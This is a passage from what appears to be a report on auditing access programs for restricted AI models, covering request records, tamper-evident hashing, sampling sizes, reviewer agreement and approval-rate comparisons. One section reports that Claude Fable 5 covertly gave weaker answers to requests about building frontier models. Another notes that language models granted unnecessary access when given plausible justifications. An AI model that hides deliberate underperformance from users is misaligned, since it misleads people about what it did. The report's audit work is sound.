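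An account manager may also turn down a request before it becomes an application. For example, a hospital might ask whether it could get access to a biology model, and the account manager might look at its details and say that it would not qualify. Under US lending rules, if a lender evaluates someone's information, decides against them and tells them so, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) treats the inquiry as a denied application. An access program could adopt the same test, but the test would depend on sales staff reporting their own conversations.

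Access requests are worth keeping even when the applicant gives up halfway. A lender has to keep its records even if the applicant never replies to a request for missing information, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Abandoned requests could show an auditor, for example, that small firms mostly stop when the form asks for a security certificate, which records of denials would not show.

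Organizations that never applied are the hardest to find. Some may not need the model, while others may have heard that they had no chance. US lending rules restrict statements that discourage people from applying, but CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records that the bureau narrowed this protection in April 2026 to focus on statements of intent to discriminate. An auditor of an access program could collect what its staff told potential applicants and survey eligible organizations that did not apply. The answers would be useful, but an auditor could not use them to count wrongful denials, because these organizations never made a request that could be denied.

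### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

A customer who nominally has access to a model can still get a weaker one. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a June 11, 2026 statement in which Anthropic explained why it had hidden such a restriction in Fable 5 and called that choice "the wrong tradeoff". The company wrote that users can probe visible safeguards, so making them robust takes time, and that invisible ones could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms.

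The restriction applied to requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed it in the 319-page system card released with the model. The original passage, which Willison also quotes, described limiting the model's effectiveness by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The Stimson Center appears to be mistaken in describing the target as attempts to train a smaller model on Fable's answers, because Anthropic listed those attempts among the cases in which users would see a notice.

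The policy was public, though easy to miss, but Anthropic did not disclose which requests it applied the policy to. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether Fable was bad at the task or Anthropic had made it worse.

Decision records would not have revealed any of this, because the affected researchers had ordinary access and no reviewer had turned them down. An auditor would also need a register of restrictions, showing what triggers each one, when it was active, whether users see a notice, and how often it affected each organization. The count by organization matters because 0.03% of all traffic could be a large part of one laboratory's work. The count would also help the auditor check whether the safeguard responded to the content of requests, as Anthropic described, or to who sent them.

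Anthropic's argument about probing is some reason to keep details from users, but a much weaker reason to keep them from an auditor who has agreed to confidentiality.

After the change, flagged requests in Anthropic's apps went visibly to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), software that connects directly to Fable receives a refusal with a reason and a category, which a developer could copy into the register. The restriction itself stayed, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out. Anthropic noted in the card's changelog that it had replaced its description of the hidden version of the restriction. Blog posts such as Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* still quote the old wording, but an auditor should be able to get every past version of a rule from the developer.

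### Checking that the list is complete

An auditor cannot tell whether a log is complete if only the company under audit wrote it. Brandes takes this point from work by Zhao and colleagues on AI agents. The auditor has to compare the log with records the company keeps for other purposes.

Grants are fairly easy to check because access leaves records. The auditor asks the engineers for a list of every account that can use the restricted model or has loosened safeguards, and matches each one to a recorded grant. Suppose 1,200 accounts have these permissions and 1,140 match. Of the other 60, perhaps 45 belong to the developer's own staff and 12 to customers the developer moved over from an older program. The remaining three need an explanation. Billing records are another check because they show who used the model, including customers who got it through a contract and organizations whose access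 should have ended.

A denied request leaves no permissions or bills, so the auditor has to search emails, support tickets and sales notes for people who asked for access. If an outside company checks applicants' identities and charges for each check, the auditor can use its invoices to count independently how many people reached that step.

The auditor can also estimate how many requests are missing from the list. Suppose the list contains 340 requests that reached staff outside the official form. The auditor searches staff email and finds 200 such requests, 170 of which are on the list. That suggests the list covers 85% of such requests, so the true total is about 340 / 0.85 = 400, and about 60 are missing. More than 60 are missing if requests made by phone are less likely to be listed than those made by email, which is probably the case.

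A simpler safeguard is to give each applicant a numbered receipt. If Corvane holds receipt 04417 and the list of requests skips from 04416 to 04418, somebody has removed Corvane's request.

### Detecting later edits

Someone can alter even a complete list before the auditor sees it. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed that decision makers use cryptographic commitments, which work roughly like sealed envelopes left with a third party. The contents stay secret, but the decision maker cannot change them later.

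For an access program, the developer could run each day's records through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to make a second file that matches the first. The developer publishes the fingerprint and keeps the records private. The calculation for day *t* would be:

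F(t) = H(F(t−1), R(t), s(t))

Here H is the hash function, F(t−1) is the previous day's fingerprint, R(t) is the day's records and s(t) is a secret random number. Including the previous fingerprint links each day's fingerprint to the one before. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the contents, for example by calculating the fingerprint of "Corvane, Advanced, denied" and seeing whether it matches.

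During the audit, the developer hands over the records and random numbers, and the auditor uses them to recalculate the fingerprints. If somebody rewrote Corvane's September reason in December, after a complaint, the record would no longer match its September fingerprint. The developer can still make honest corrections, but only by adding new entries with their own dates.

Kroll and colleagues also suggested that a decision maker could commit to a decision rule in advance and later prove that it had followed the rule, without revealing what the rule was. This could work for an automatic check that an account has a security key, but not for a reviewer's judgement that an applicant would strengthen cybersecurity, because there is no program to commit to.

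A fingerprint also cannot show that an entry was true when the reviewer made it. If Reviewer 12 turned Corvane down for being a rival but wrote "less than two years' experience", the fingerprint would still match. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. To catch a false reason, the auditor needs evidence the reviewer did not control, such as Corvane's own copy of what it submitted. If that copy includes a three-year contract that is missing from the developer's file, the auditor should ask who removed it.

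## Choosing which requests to examine

An auditor with a complete list of requests has to decide which files to read. If an access program received 2,000 requests in a year, granted 1,400 and denied 600, and each file took two hours to read, one person would need about two years to read them all. Most auditors would therefore read a sample, and what they can conclude depends on how they choose it.

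### Random and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every request has the same chance of selection. The sample can differ from the other requests only by chance, and the auditor can calculate how large that difference is likely to be. In a targeted sample, the auditor picks files that look suspicious, such as approvals with no evidence attached. This works better for finding problems, but the auditor can't use the results to estimate the error rate across all requests.

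*Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a booklet for bank examiners at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), illustrates the difference with a hypothetical bank. Examiners pick 24 of 100 loans, including all four in the riskiest categories, and find that the bank gave the wrong accounting status to those four and to one of the other 20. The examiners may report five errors in 24 loans, but they may not conclude that about a fifth of the bank's loans have the wrong status.

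An audit that starts from complaints also uses a targeted sample. It would find some wrongful denials but almost no wrongful grants, because people wrongly given access don't complain.

### What a sample without errors shows

Suppose the auditor reads *n* random files and finds that every decision was correct. Some unread decisions may still be wrong. If a share *p* of all decisions were wrong, each decision the auditor read would have a 1 − p chance of being correct, and the chance that all *n* were correct would be (1 − p)^n.

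With an error rate of 5%, ten files would all be correct about 60% of the time, so ten correct files prove little. For 59 files the chance falls just below 5%. An auditor who finds no errors in 59 files can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, because at any higher rate such a clean sample would occur less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05 for *n* gives the number of files needed:

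n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The auditor needs 59 files for "below 5%" (58.4, rounded up) and 299 for "below 1%" (298.1, rounded up). Dividing three by the number of files gives a quick approximation of the upper limit on the rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, who warned against assuming that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

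The result applies to all 2,000 requests together. A random sample of 59 would include only about 18 denials, and if all 18 were correct, the auditor could conclude only that the error rate among denials is below about 15%. Wrongful grants and wrongful denials harm different people, so the auditor should draw 59 grants and 59 denials. If the rules changed during the year, as they did at least twice in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, an auditor who wants a separate conclusion about each version needs a separate sample for each.

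The formula also assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US public companies, warns that an auditor can examine every item and still miss a mistake. If the auditor notices only half of the wrongful decisions, finding none in 59 files supports the conclusion that fewer than 10% of decisions are wrongful, rather than fewer than 5%.

### Smaller programs

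The formula treats the supply of requests as endless. In a real program, every correct file the auditor reads leaves fewer correct ones among the rest, so a sample without errors is slightly stronger evidence than the formula suggests. Adjusting for this is called a finite-population correction. If *K* of *N* decisions are wrong, each wrong one has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, and the chance of missing them all is approximately:

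(1 − n/N)^K

An exact calculation for the 2,000 requests reduces 299 files to 277 and 59 to 58. The reduction is larger in a small program. To support "below 5%" for 200 grants, roughly the number of organizations in Project Glasswing by June, an auditor would need 51 files instead of 59. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the US Government Accountability Office publishes with the federal inspectors general, notes that adjusting for population size generally has little effect unless the sample is more than a tenth of the population.

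### What one error changes

If an auditor finds one error in 60 files, the observed rate is only 1.7%, but the auditor can no longer say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* gives an upper limit of 4.9% for 60 files with no errors, 7.7% with one and 10.2% with two. As a rule of thumb, the first error raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of files examined. Cook (2023) also gets about 4.7/n in *First time seeing a rare event*, using a slightly different method.

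An auditor who expects an occasional error should plan a larger sample from the start. With 93 files, the auditor can find one error and still conclude that the error rate is below 5%. But it would be wrong to read 59 files, find an error and then read 34 more, because this gives the program two chances to pass. A program with a true error rate of 5% would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. GAO tells its auditors not to judge an enlarged sample by the original tables. OCC bars examiners from changing the error rate they are testing for, or the confidence level, after selecting the files.

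If the developer cannot produce a file and no other evidence can replace it, GAO's rule is to count it as an error. Otherwise a developer could improve its results by losing its worst files.

The auditor also has to find out why each error happened. A misread date is probably an isolated mistake. But if a reviewer approved an unqualified firm after an email from an executive, the auditor should look for other requests in which that executive took an interest, even if the overall error rate is low.

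### Rare but serious mistakes

Suppose seven of the 1,400 grants were wrongful, a rate of 0.5%. In a random sample of 59 grants, each of the seven has a 4.2% chance of selection, so the chance of missing all of them is about 0.958^7, or 74%. If the sample missed them all, the auditor would truthfully report that fewer than 5% of grants were wrongful, but that would not be reassuring if one of the seven had gone to a criminal group.

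To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the seven, the auditor would have to read 487 grants, more than a third of the total. Random sampling is a poor way to find a few bad decisions. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should individually examine any item for which they cannot justify the risk of leaving its selection to chance. For an access program, these might be all grants of the most dangerous capabilities, if there are few enough to read.

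### Combining the two approaches

The auditor can sort the requests into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each, taking a larger share from groups where errors are more likely or more serious. In the plan below, each request goes into the first group that fits it, so nobody counts it twice. The error counts are invented.

| Group | Requests | Files read | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
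|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senior person intervened | 40 | 40 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Decision later reversed | 60 | 30 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Borderline case | 150 | 50 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Unusually fast approval | 100 | 25 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Other denials | 450 | 75 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Other grants | 1,200 | 80 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Total | 2,000 | 300 | | 19 | 60 |

Interventions come first because they are the most likely route for favoritism. Bank examiners similarly sample loans that a bank approved even though the applicant's credit score was below its cutoff. In a reversed case, either the first or the second decision may have been wrong. A borderline case could be one in which two reviewers disagreed, and an unusually fast approval one that took less than an hour. The auditor should write down these definitions, and the reasons for them, before selecting any files. When the Financial Reporting Council, the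 UK's audit regulator, examined how seven large firms choose samples, it found that auditors rarely recorded why they had singled out particular items. Its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* gives the example of teams that tested everything above a certain size with little or no explanation of why they chose that size.

The auditor found errors in 19 of 300 files, or 6.3%, but this overstates the program's error rate because the sample contains so many suspicious cases. To correct for this, the auditor weighted each file by the number of requests it represents. The auditor read 80 of the 1,200 other grants, so the one error found there counts as 15. Adding up the weighted errors gives an estimate of 60 wrongful decisions among the 2,000 requests, or 3%.

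The standard formula gives a margin of error of about 35 decisions either way. A simple random sample of 300 files would be about as precise, but it would include only about six of the 40 interventions, where this auditor found seven errors. However, the formula is unreliable when there are so few errors. About two thirds of the uncertainty comes from the other grants, where the auditor found one error. According to the McGraw Hill table, one error in 80 files is compatible with a rate as high as 5.8%, which would mean about 70 wrongful grants in that group alone.

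The plan also depends on choosing the right warning signs. The auditor would find all seven wrongful grants in the earlier example if each followed a recorded intervention, but would miss all seven about 62% of the time if they were among the 1,200 other grants. A wrongful grant could be among those 1,200 if an executive telephoned the reviewer and nobody recorded the call.

### Who draws the sample

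The auditor has to draw the sample, because the calculations above are not valid if the developer chooses the files. A developer that knew about the seven wrongful grants could leave them out, and even an honest one might send the files that were easiest to find.

Security auditors already choose for themselves which cases to examine. *SOC 2 Challenges*, a guide to a common type of security audit from the accounting firm Keiter, describes how auditors check that a company promptly removes departing employees' computer access. They ask for a list of everyone who left during the audit period and pick the names to check.

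The auditor should also avoid picking files by eye, because people tend to skip thick files or the first entry on a page without noticing. The FRC found teams that had recorded their selection as random when they had picked items without any fixed method. A better way is to have a computer give each request a random number, sort the list by that number and take requests from the top until the sample is complete.

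The developer should hand over the full list of requests, with the details needed to sort them into groups, before it learns which files the auditor wants. It should then supply those files quickly, so that nobody has time to alter them. To show that the auditor didn't choose files to embarrass the developer, the two sides could agree to seed the random number generator with a public lottery result announced after the developer hands over the list.

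### Sample sizes in other audits

Auditors who test a company's internal controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment, often read fewer files. KirkpatrickPrice, a security audit firm, generally samples 10% of the items, with a minimum of three and a maximum of 30, according to its *Understanding Your SOC 1 Report*. For controls that operate several times a day, FRC found that the seven firms sampled 10 to 60 items, although they rarely used either extreme. Two firms let their teams plan for one error by raising the sample from 25 items to 40.

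The table shows what a sample of each size would establish about a large access program if the auditor found no errors.

| Practice | Files | Highest error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sample in the FRC review | 10 | 25.9% |
| Two firms in the FRC review, no errors expected | 25 | 11.3% |
| KirkpatrickPrice maximum | 30 | 9.6% |
| GAO control test | 45 | 6.5% |
| PCAOB example | 60 | 4.9% |

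If an auditor checks 30 of 2,000 files and finds no errors, up to about 190 of the decisions could still be wrong. These auditors accept weaker evidence partly because they have other sources. GAO generally uses 90% confidence for control tests, because its auditors also check the accounts directly. At that level, 45 error-free files are enough to conclude that the error rate is below 5%. A failed control may also do no harm, since a payment that nobody approved may still have been proper. In an access audit, a wrongful grant or denial is itself the harm, so an auditor who copied the smaller samples would learn too little.

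GAO's method for testing whether transactions comply with the law is a closer match. If an agency's own compliance checks work well, its auditors may accept 80% confidence and examine 32 files. If the checks don't work, they use 95% confidence and examine 58 files, one fewer than the formula requires. An access auditor could likewise read fewer files at a developer that has a second person check each decision, but only after testing whether those checks catch mistakes.

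## Testing whether the same request gets the same answer

The sampling plan depends on the auditor being able to recognize a wrongful decision. Auditors can usually do this when the rule is something like two years' experience. It is harder when reviewers must judge whether an applicant would strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem, as OpenAI's do, because two careful people could disagree and the auditor would only add a third opinion. But the auditor can still test whether the program would give the same request the same answer twice by using re-decision, in which a second reviewer decides a past request without seeing the first outcome.

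### How re-decision works

For Corvane Security, the invented firm whose record appears above, the steps would be:

1. The auditor removes the outcome, the reason code, the first reviewer's number and everything that arrived after the decision, such as the older contract that Corvane sent in October.
2. The auditor replaces Corvane's name and other identifying details with invented ones, and takes out the account manager's email.
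3. A second reviewer from the same team decides the request under version 3 of the criteria, which applied in September, and writes down a reason.
4. The auditor compares the two outcomes and the two reasons. Two denials for different reasons count as a partial disagreement.
5. A panel settles the disagreements without knowing which decision came first.

Hiding the applicant's identity is difficult because Anthropic's Red Team Access can require public information about a firm's services, which reviewers can't find for an invented firm. The auditor would have to give the second reviewer whatever the first one found, so any mistake in the first search would carry over. Reviewers may also recognize a famous company from its description. The auditor could ask them to guess the applicant after deciding, and report results separately for the files where they guessed correctly.

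Reviewers may take more care when they know they are being checked, so the auditor should put the files in their normal queue if possible. This works only if the criteria haven't changed, because asking reviewers to apply old criteria would reveal the test.

### Why the answers differ

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgement "noise". *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, summarizes the three types in their book. Level noise means some people are stricter than others on average. Pattern noise means people respond differently to particular cases, such as when one reviewer distrusts startups and another distrusts universities. Occasion noise means the same person gives different answers on different days.

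To measure occasion noise, the variation in one reviewer's answers to the same request at different times, the auditor gives some files back to the original reviewer after a few months. Suppose reviewers change their own answer on 8 files in 100, while a different reviewer disagrees with the original answer on 20. Then 8 of those 20 disagreements reflect occasion noise, and the other 12 reflect lasting differences between reviewers. The figure of 8 may be too low if reviewers remember their old files.

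A change in the criteria can look like noise, because two reviewers using different versions can disagree and both be correct under their own version. The auditor can measure the effect of the change by having reviewers decide the same files under both versions. If 20 of 100 answers differ from the original decisions under the old criteria and 35 differ under the new ones, the new criteria probably account for most of the increase.

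### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers each decide 100 files.

| | Second reviewer grants | Second reviewer denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer grants | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First reviewer denies | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 files, but some of that agreement would occur even if they decided by lottery. If each granted 70% of requests at random, both would grant 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both would deny 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

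κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With only 100 files, the margin of error is about 0.19 either way.

The correction matters most in programs that approve nearly everyone. If two reviewers each grant 90 of 100 files and deny 10, they can agree on 82 and still have a kappa of zero. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for more than two reviewers. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) used it to compare four AI models that checked whether software followed its design rules. The models' average agreement was 0.833, only slightly higher than the reviewers' 0.82, but their kappa was 0.724 because chance agreement was just 0.397.

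An auditor should publish the whole table along with kappa, because kappa is a poor guide to which reviewer is stricter. If the first reviewer alone had granted 18 of the 20 disputed files and the second alone had granted the other 2, kappa would rise slightly, to 0.54, even though the second reviewer would clearly be harsher. The actual table also shows applicants how the disagreement affects them, since the second reviewer would have let in 10 of the 30 the first turned away.

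### Insurers, judges and conference papers

Kahneman became interested in noise, the variation in people's judgments of the same case, while consulting for an insurance company. He told Contagious, a marketing magazine, that he had many underwriters price the same realistic cases and asked executives how much two underwriters would differ. The executives expected about 10%, but the measured difference was 55%, according to *Our Noisy Minds*, an interview with him on the podcast Hidden Brain. He also told the bank UBS about an older experiment in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same defendants on paper. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by four years on average.

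Those were exercises, and the participants may have been less careful than they would be with a real customer or defendant. In 2014 the machine learning conference NeurIPS ran the test on real decisions. Its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees review about 170 of 1,678 submissions. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers in the final comparison (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021).

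Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version of the experiment, run in 2021. They copied a random 10% of submissions and gave the copies to different committees, which did not know about the experiment. Of 882 papers, 203 (23.0%) got opposite answers, compared with 35.1% if the committees had decided at random. This gives a kappa of about 0.34. One committee would have rejected just over half of the papers that the other accepted.

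The organizers then asked committee leaders about the disagreements. In 48% of the answers they called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. In some cases, one committee had found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. So a disagreement can reflect a close call, a difference in values or a mistake, and a panel has to find out which.

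Access reviewers should do better than this when they check facts such as certifications and client references. They may do no better when they judge an applicant's value to cybersecurity, which resembles judging the quality of research. Having few places to offer could also make decisions less consistent. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the other committee would have left out 88.8% of the papers chosen for special talks, which were about 3% of the total. A developer that has places for only a few of many good laboratories might choose almost as arbitrarily, even if its reviewers are excellent.

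### Comparing reviewers without deciding twice

An easier test is to compare past decisions by different officials, as Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag (2007) did for US asylum cases in *Refugee Roulette*. They analyzed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. Grant rates varied widely even among officials in the same office who had each handled many applicants from the same country. An applicant's chances also depended strongly on having a lawyer and on the judge's gender and previous work.

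Each of these immigration cases was decided only once. TRAC, a research group that publishes immigration court data, explains that judges who receive enough randomly assigned cases should get about the same mix of strong and weak ones. Large differences in their denial rates must then come from something other than the merits of the claims.

An access program could use the same method if it assigned requests to reviewers at random. Suppose Reviewer 7 grants 85% of 200 requests and Reviewer 12 grants 60% of another 200. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than nine percentage points, so a 25-point gap almost certainly means the reviewers apply different standards. The comparison fails if Reviewer 12 handles all the difficult cases. Comparing grant rates also misses pattern noise. Both reviewers in the kappa table granted 70% of requests, yet they disagreed on a fifth of the files.

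### Committees for genetic data

The closest precedent for AI access decisions comes from human genetics. Misused genetic data can expose its donors, so many repositories release it only to researchers approved by a data access committee. For data in the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) database, an official at the applicant's institution first approves the request. A committee then checks that the research fits the limits in the donors' consent forms, according to NCBI, the NIH center that runs the database.

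Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, list three questions that genomic data access committees generally ask: whether the proposed use is permitted, whether the researcher is qualified, and whether the project has the necessary ethical approvals. OpenAI asks much the same questions of laboratories that want to use its biology models. Both kinds of review can hold back research if they are too strict or allow misuse if they are too lax.

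The committees review and decide on requests in different ways. Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, surveyed 35 committee members around the world. In 11% of cases a single member reviewed requests, in 52% a few members did, and in 37% the full committee did. For the final decision, 41% reported a majority vote, 41% a requirement that everyone agree, and 15% a decision by the chair.

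The rule for combining reviewers' votes could alone change the answer. Suppose each member of a five-person committee independently has an 80% chance of supporting a certain request. A single reviewer would approve it 80% of the time, a majority vote 94% of the time, and a unanimous vote only 33% of the time. Real members talk to each other, so the differences would be smaller, but an applicant would still want to know which rule applies. An AI company could create the same problem by requiring two reviewers to agree for one access tier and using a single reviewer for another.

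Committees also look at different evidence. In the survey, 19% of members said their committee always consulted the original consent form, while 12% said it never did. 29% said that members interpreting the data-sharing terms differently delayed decisions. This suggests disagreement, but it doesn't measure how often a different committee would have reached a different decision.

Nobody appears to have sent the same request to several committees to measure whether they give the same answer. GA4GH, an international standards body for genetic data, says that differing procedures can sometimes cause inconsistencies, even within a single committee. EGA's *Best Practices*, guidance from a European genetic data archive, gives a similar warning. Neither organization says how often this happens. *Controlled Access under Review*, an earlier study of these committees, found so little public information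 about some databases' procedures that evaluating them was "difficult, if not impossible".

The evidence about waiting times is better. In NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management*, a researcher who answered a 2017 consultation wrote that several committees took one to three business days but that the process was "absolutely abysmal" in others. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) describes a childhood cancer project that requested data from many repositories. Approval usually took two to three months and sometimes more than six. The team also received one denial, in January 2018, because the data would soon be on a new cloud platform, but the data were still not there 14 months later.

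These applicants asked different committees for different data, so their experience doesn't show whether reviewers were inconsistent or some requests were harder. Approval rates have the same problem. NIH's *Data Access Request (DAR) Approvals and Disapprovals by Data Access Committee (DAC)* covers committees that each serve particular institutes, and a committee with many denials may receive worse applications. An AI developer would learn more about its own consistency from re-deciding 100 of its files than from this literature.

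### Software as a second reviewer

Geneticists have tested whether software can reproduce a committee's decisions. Their system, DUOS, uses standard labels for what donors allowed and what researchers want to do. For example, if donors allowed general research, the software recommends approving a request for health research because it is a kind of general research. *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021) reports that the labels could express 118 of 123 sets of donor limits and all 52 research proposals, and that the software always agreed with the committee. According to Rahimzadeh and colleagues, the comparison covered 51 requests.

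Even if those 51 were a random sample, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 5.7%, by the formula for samples without errors. The result would also be weaker evidence if nearly all the requests were approved, because software that approved everything would score almost as well. The software checks only whether the use is permitted. It gives identical answers to identical labels, but researchers label their own requests, and two people might label the same project differently.

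An access program could safely automate checks such as whether a business registration is a year old, but people who make access decisions resist going much further. All 13 committee members interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* (Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues, 2024) rejected fully automated access decisions. In the earlier survey, though, only 23% of respondents had no interest in automating any category of request.

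Unlike fixed rules, language models can read free-text applications. *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash applied written policies to 14 invented requests for company data. It got 10 right, and its mistakes included offering conditional access in three of the five cases it should have denied. Adding fixed rules, such as denying any request without a stated purpose, raised the score to 13. Over five runs, 13 of the 14 decisions stayed the same. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but combining fixed rules with a model's judgement looks sensible.

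A persuasive applicant may be a bigger problem. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compared models' decisions about app permissions with people's. Without additional context, the models matched the majority on 75% to 89% of tasks, but on only 50% to 67% of the sensitive ones. Some models also granted unnecessary access when the app offered a plausible justification, as an impostor seeking a hacking model would certainly do.

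More recent models can be quite repeatable and still wrong. In *Privacy Conductor* (2026), seven model configurations decided who should have access to documents, and identical reruns changed between 13 and 124 of 2,520 decisions, or 0.5% to 4.9%. Yet the access lists from Anthropic's Opus 4.8 matched the written policy only 55% of the time, and those from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 only 23%. According to the paper, this happens because a document's content doesn't determine who may read it, so an accountable person has to supply the rest of the policy. A model would have the same problem if it had to decide access requests using a developer's vague public criteria.

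The choice of model also matters. In *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), a study of AI memory, three models judged the same 100 test cases and matched the majority of ten human judges on 99, 79 and 58 of them. A developer that replaced its reviewers with the lowest-scoring model might get very consistent decisions that repeat the same mistake in every similar application. It would be better to have a model re-decide all 2,000 requests and have people review those where it disagrees with the original reviewer. The auditor should choose a model from another company and still draw a random sample, since the model may miss the same things the reviewers missed.

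### When everyone agrees and everyone is wrong

The main objection to re-decision, that consistent answers can still be wrong, applies to human reviewers too. If the whole team believes that a firm with a plain website cannot be serious, two reviewers will both reject a qualified startup, and their shared mistake will be scored as agreement when kappa is calculated. Training can raise kappa by teaching everyone the same mistake. To look for shared errors, the auditor can mix some files the reviewers agreed on into those the panel receives, without marking which are which.

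Disagreement between reviewers is more informative than agreement. If each request has one correct answer under the criteria, one reviewer must be wrong whenever one grants a request and the other denies it. The two reviewers in the table disagreed on 20 files, so on that assumption at least 20 of their 200 decisions (10%) were wrong. If the panel finds that both answers were defensible, the criteria are too vague for an applicant to know who qualifies.

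Re-decision can also help detect favoritism. Suppose second reviewers deny 10 of 70 ordinary grants but 12 of 30 grants that followed an email from an executive. Noise should affect both groups, and the second reviewers never saw the emails, so a gap between 14% and 40% suggests that the emails influenced the first decisions. The gap could also arise because executives write mostly about borderline cases. The auditor can test this by comparing the 30 files with equally borderline ones that no executive wrote about.

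## Comparing approval rates between groups of applicants

An auditor who suspects that a program favors its customers can start by comparing its approval rates for customers and other applicants. Lending and hiring laws specify which groups to compare, but for an access program the auditor has to choose the groups and decide which reasons for a difference would be improper.

### Proper and improper factors

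An auditor can classify most factors by asking two questions. The first is whether the program's criteria named the factor at the time of the decision. If they did, using it was proper. If they didn't, the second question is whether the factor is evidence about something the criteria did name. If it is, a reviewer may use it only for that purpose and must treat all applicants who raise the same concern alike. Using any other factor is improper.

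Under Anthropic's October grounds for denial, for example, a reviewer could properly reject a firm because a law in its country could force it to hand over access. Rejecting the firm just for being foreign would be improper, as would rejecting it and then admitting a large customer subject to the same law.

| Factor | Proper use | Improper use |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customer | The criteria limit the program to customers | A bigger contract improves an applicant's chances |
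| Investor | None, unless the criteria say so | Any other use |
| Rival | Evidence that it would break a published rule, such as a ban on training its own model on the answers | Holding back a competitor's products |
| Critic | Evidence that it broke the terms of use | Punishing criticism |
| Small organization | Evidence that required security controls are missing | Assuming that small firms have weak security |
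| Foreign organization | A specific legal or security risk named in the criteria | Preferring domestic applicants without a rule |
| Politically connected | A public body's responsibility for vital systems | Rewarding allies or punishing opponents |

A reviewer could use a broad criterion such as "risk" to justify almost any rejection. When a reviewer cites one, the auditor should ask what the specific risk was and check whether the program approved other applicants who posed the same risk.

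OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program admits only existing customers, so an auditor has no other applicants to compare them with. The auditor could still compare approval rates between large and small customers.

The auditor should record each applicant's status on the day it applied. If a firm buys a subscription because it received access, counting it as a customer would make the program look biased towards customers. The auditor should also choose the groups before seeing any results. Testing 20 unrelated groupings, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm about 64% of the time.

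### The approval-rate ratio

The approval-rate ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose that in the invented program with 2,000 requests, reviewers approved 640 of 800 customers (80%) and 760 of 1,200 other applicants (63%). The ratio is:

(760 / 1,200) / (640 / 800) = 0.79

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978 to check whether hiring tests screened out one group much more than another. The invented program fails, but it would have passed with eight more approvals among the other applicants.

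The rule also doesn't account for sample size or denial rates. Chance would almost never produce a gap this large among 2,000 applicants. The program denied non-customers nearly twice as often as customers (37% against 20%), a difference that the approval ratio of 0.79 understates.

### Splitting the applicants by security controls

The gap might have a good explanation. Suppose the program's criteria require security controls, and the auditor separates applicants with strong controls from those with weak ones.

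| | Customers approved | Others approved |
|---|---|---|
| Strong controls | 540 of 600 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Weak controls | 100 of 200 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| All | 640 of 800 (80%) | 760 of 1,200 (63%) |

The gap vanishes. Customers did better overall because three quarters of them had strong controls, compared with a third of the others.

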